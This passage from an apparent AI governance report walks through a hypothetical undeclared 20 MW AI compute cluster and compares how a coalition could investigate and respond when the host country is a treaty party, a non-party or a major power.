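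### One hidden cluster in three different countries

Suppose satellite images show large cooling towers on a small building in a country that makes no AI chips. Nobody has declared the site. It draws about 20 MW, enough for 20,000 H100e, and an informant says that a foreign AI developer is renting the whole site. The chips would have cost $680 million at the H100's release price. The capacity is about 26 times what a Chinese company could rent without its supplier needing a US licence.

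| | Host is a party | Host is a non-party | Host is a major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the host broken a promise? | Yes, if it should have declared the site | No | Yes, if it has joined |
| How can the coalition investigate? | Inspectors, electricity and customs records | Satellites, export papers, informants | Mostly intelligence, unless the host cooperates |
| Who can stop the chips quickly? | The host | The host, but it has no duty to | Only the host |
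| Main source of pressure | The host's duties under the agreement | Access to new chips | Threat to resume a restricted activity |

**If the host is a party**, the coalition asks for an explanation. On the fifth day the host says the building is a cryptocurrency mine. The satellite images and the informant are enough to justify an inspection, which begins the next day. Until then, the draft treaty allows officials to search vehicles leaving the site. The inspectors check that randomly chosen servers run, count the chips and copy the serial numbers, which lead to the trader who imported the chips. The host cuts the power that evening.

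The operator gets no new chips until it has declared everything it owns. The coalition can also freeze the operator's assets if the operator knew what its customer was doing. If the developer's home government is also a party, it has to investigate the developer. Otherwise, the coalition can put the developer on its common list. A host that didn't know about the site and cooperated gets only a warning and perhaps help with its register. The chips return to use under monitoring.

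If the developer has already finished its model, the inspectors can delete the copy in the data centre but can't know whether there are others.

**If the host is a non-party**, it doesn't have to explain anything or let anyone in. The coalition has the satellite images, the informant and perhaps export papers in which the buyer promised to use the chips for something else. If those papers were false, prosecutors would have a case against the trader and possibly the operator, though the coalition would need less proof to refuse to sell the operator more chips.

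These measures could stop the site from growing, but at half its peak it would still perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. The coalition's best chance of stopping it sooner may be the developer's home government, which can order the company to end the rental even though the data centre is abroad. If that government refuses, the coalition can warn banks that finance the operator and offer the host country easier access to chips if it puts the site under monitoring. Suspending sales to the whole country would come later. It would work less well on a country that already had all the chips it wanted than on one that was planning more data centres.

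**If the host is a major power**, it can probably block a collective finding against itself, and it may be able to replace the chips with ones from its own factories. The 20,000 H100e would matter mainly as a sign of the government's intentions and a reason to suspect that it might have hidden other sites, since the largest known data centre has 38 times as much capacity.

The coalition could still act against the developer and the operator if they had business abroad, but the host might retaliate against the members that took part. The other major power would probably ask for an inspection privately and offer one of its own sites in return. If the host refused, the other power could stop admitting inspectors itself or resume training runs it had agreed to give up, but it would have to decide whether responding to one hidden cluster was worth losing the rest of the agreement.
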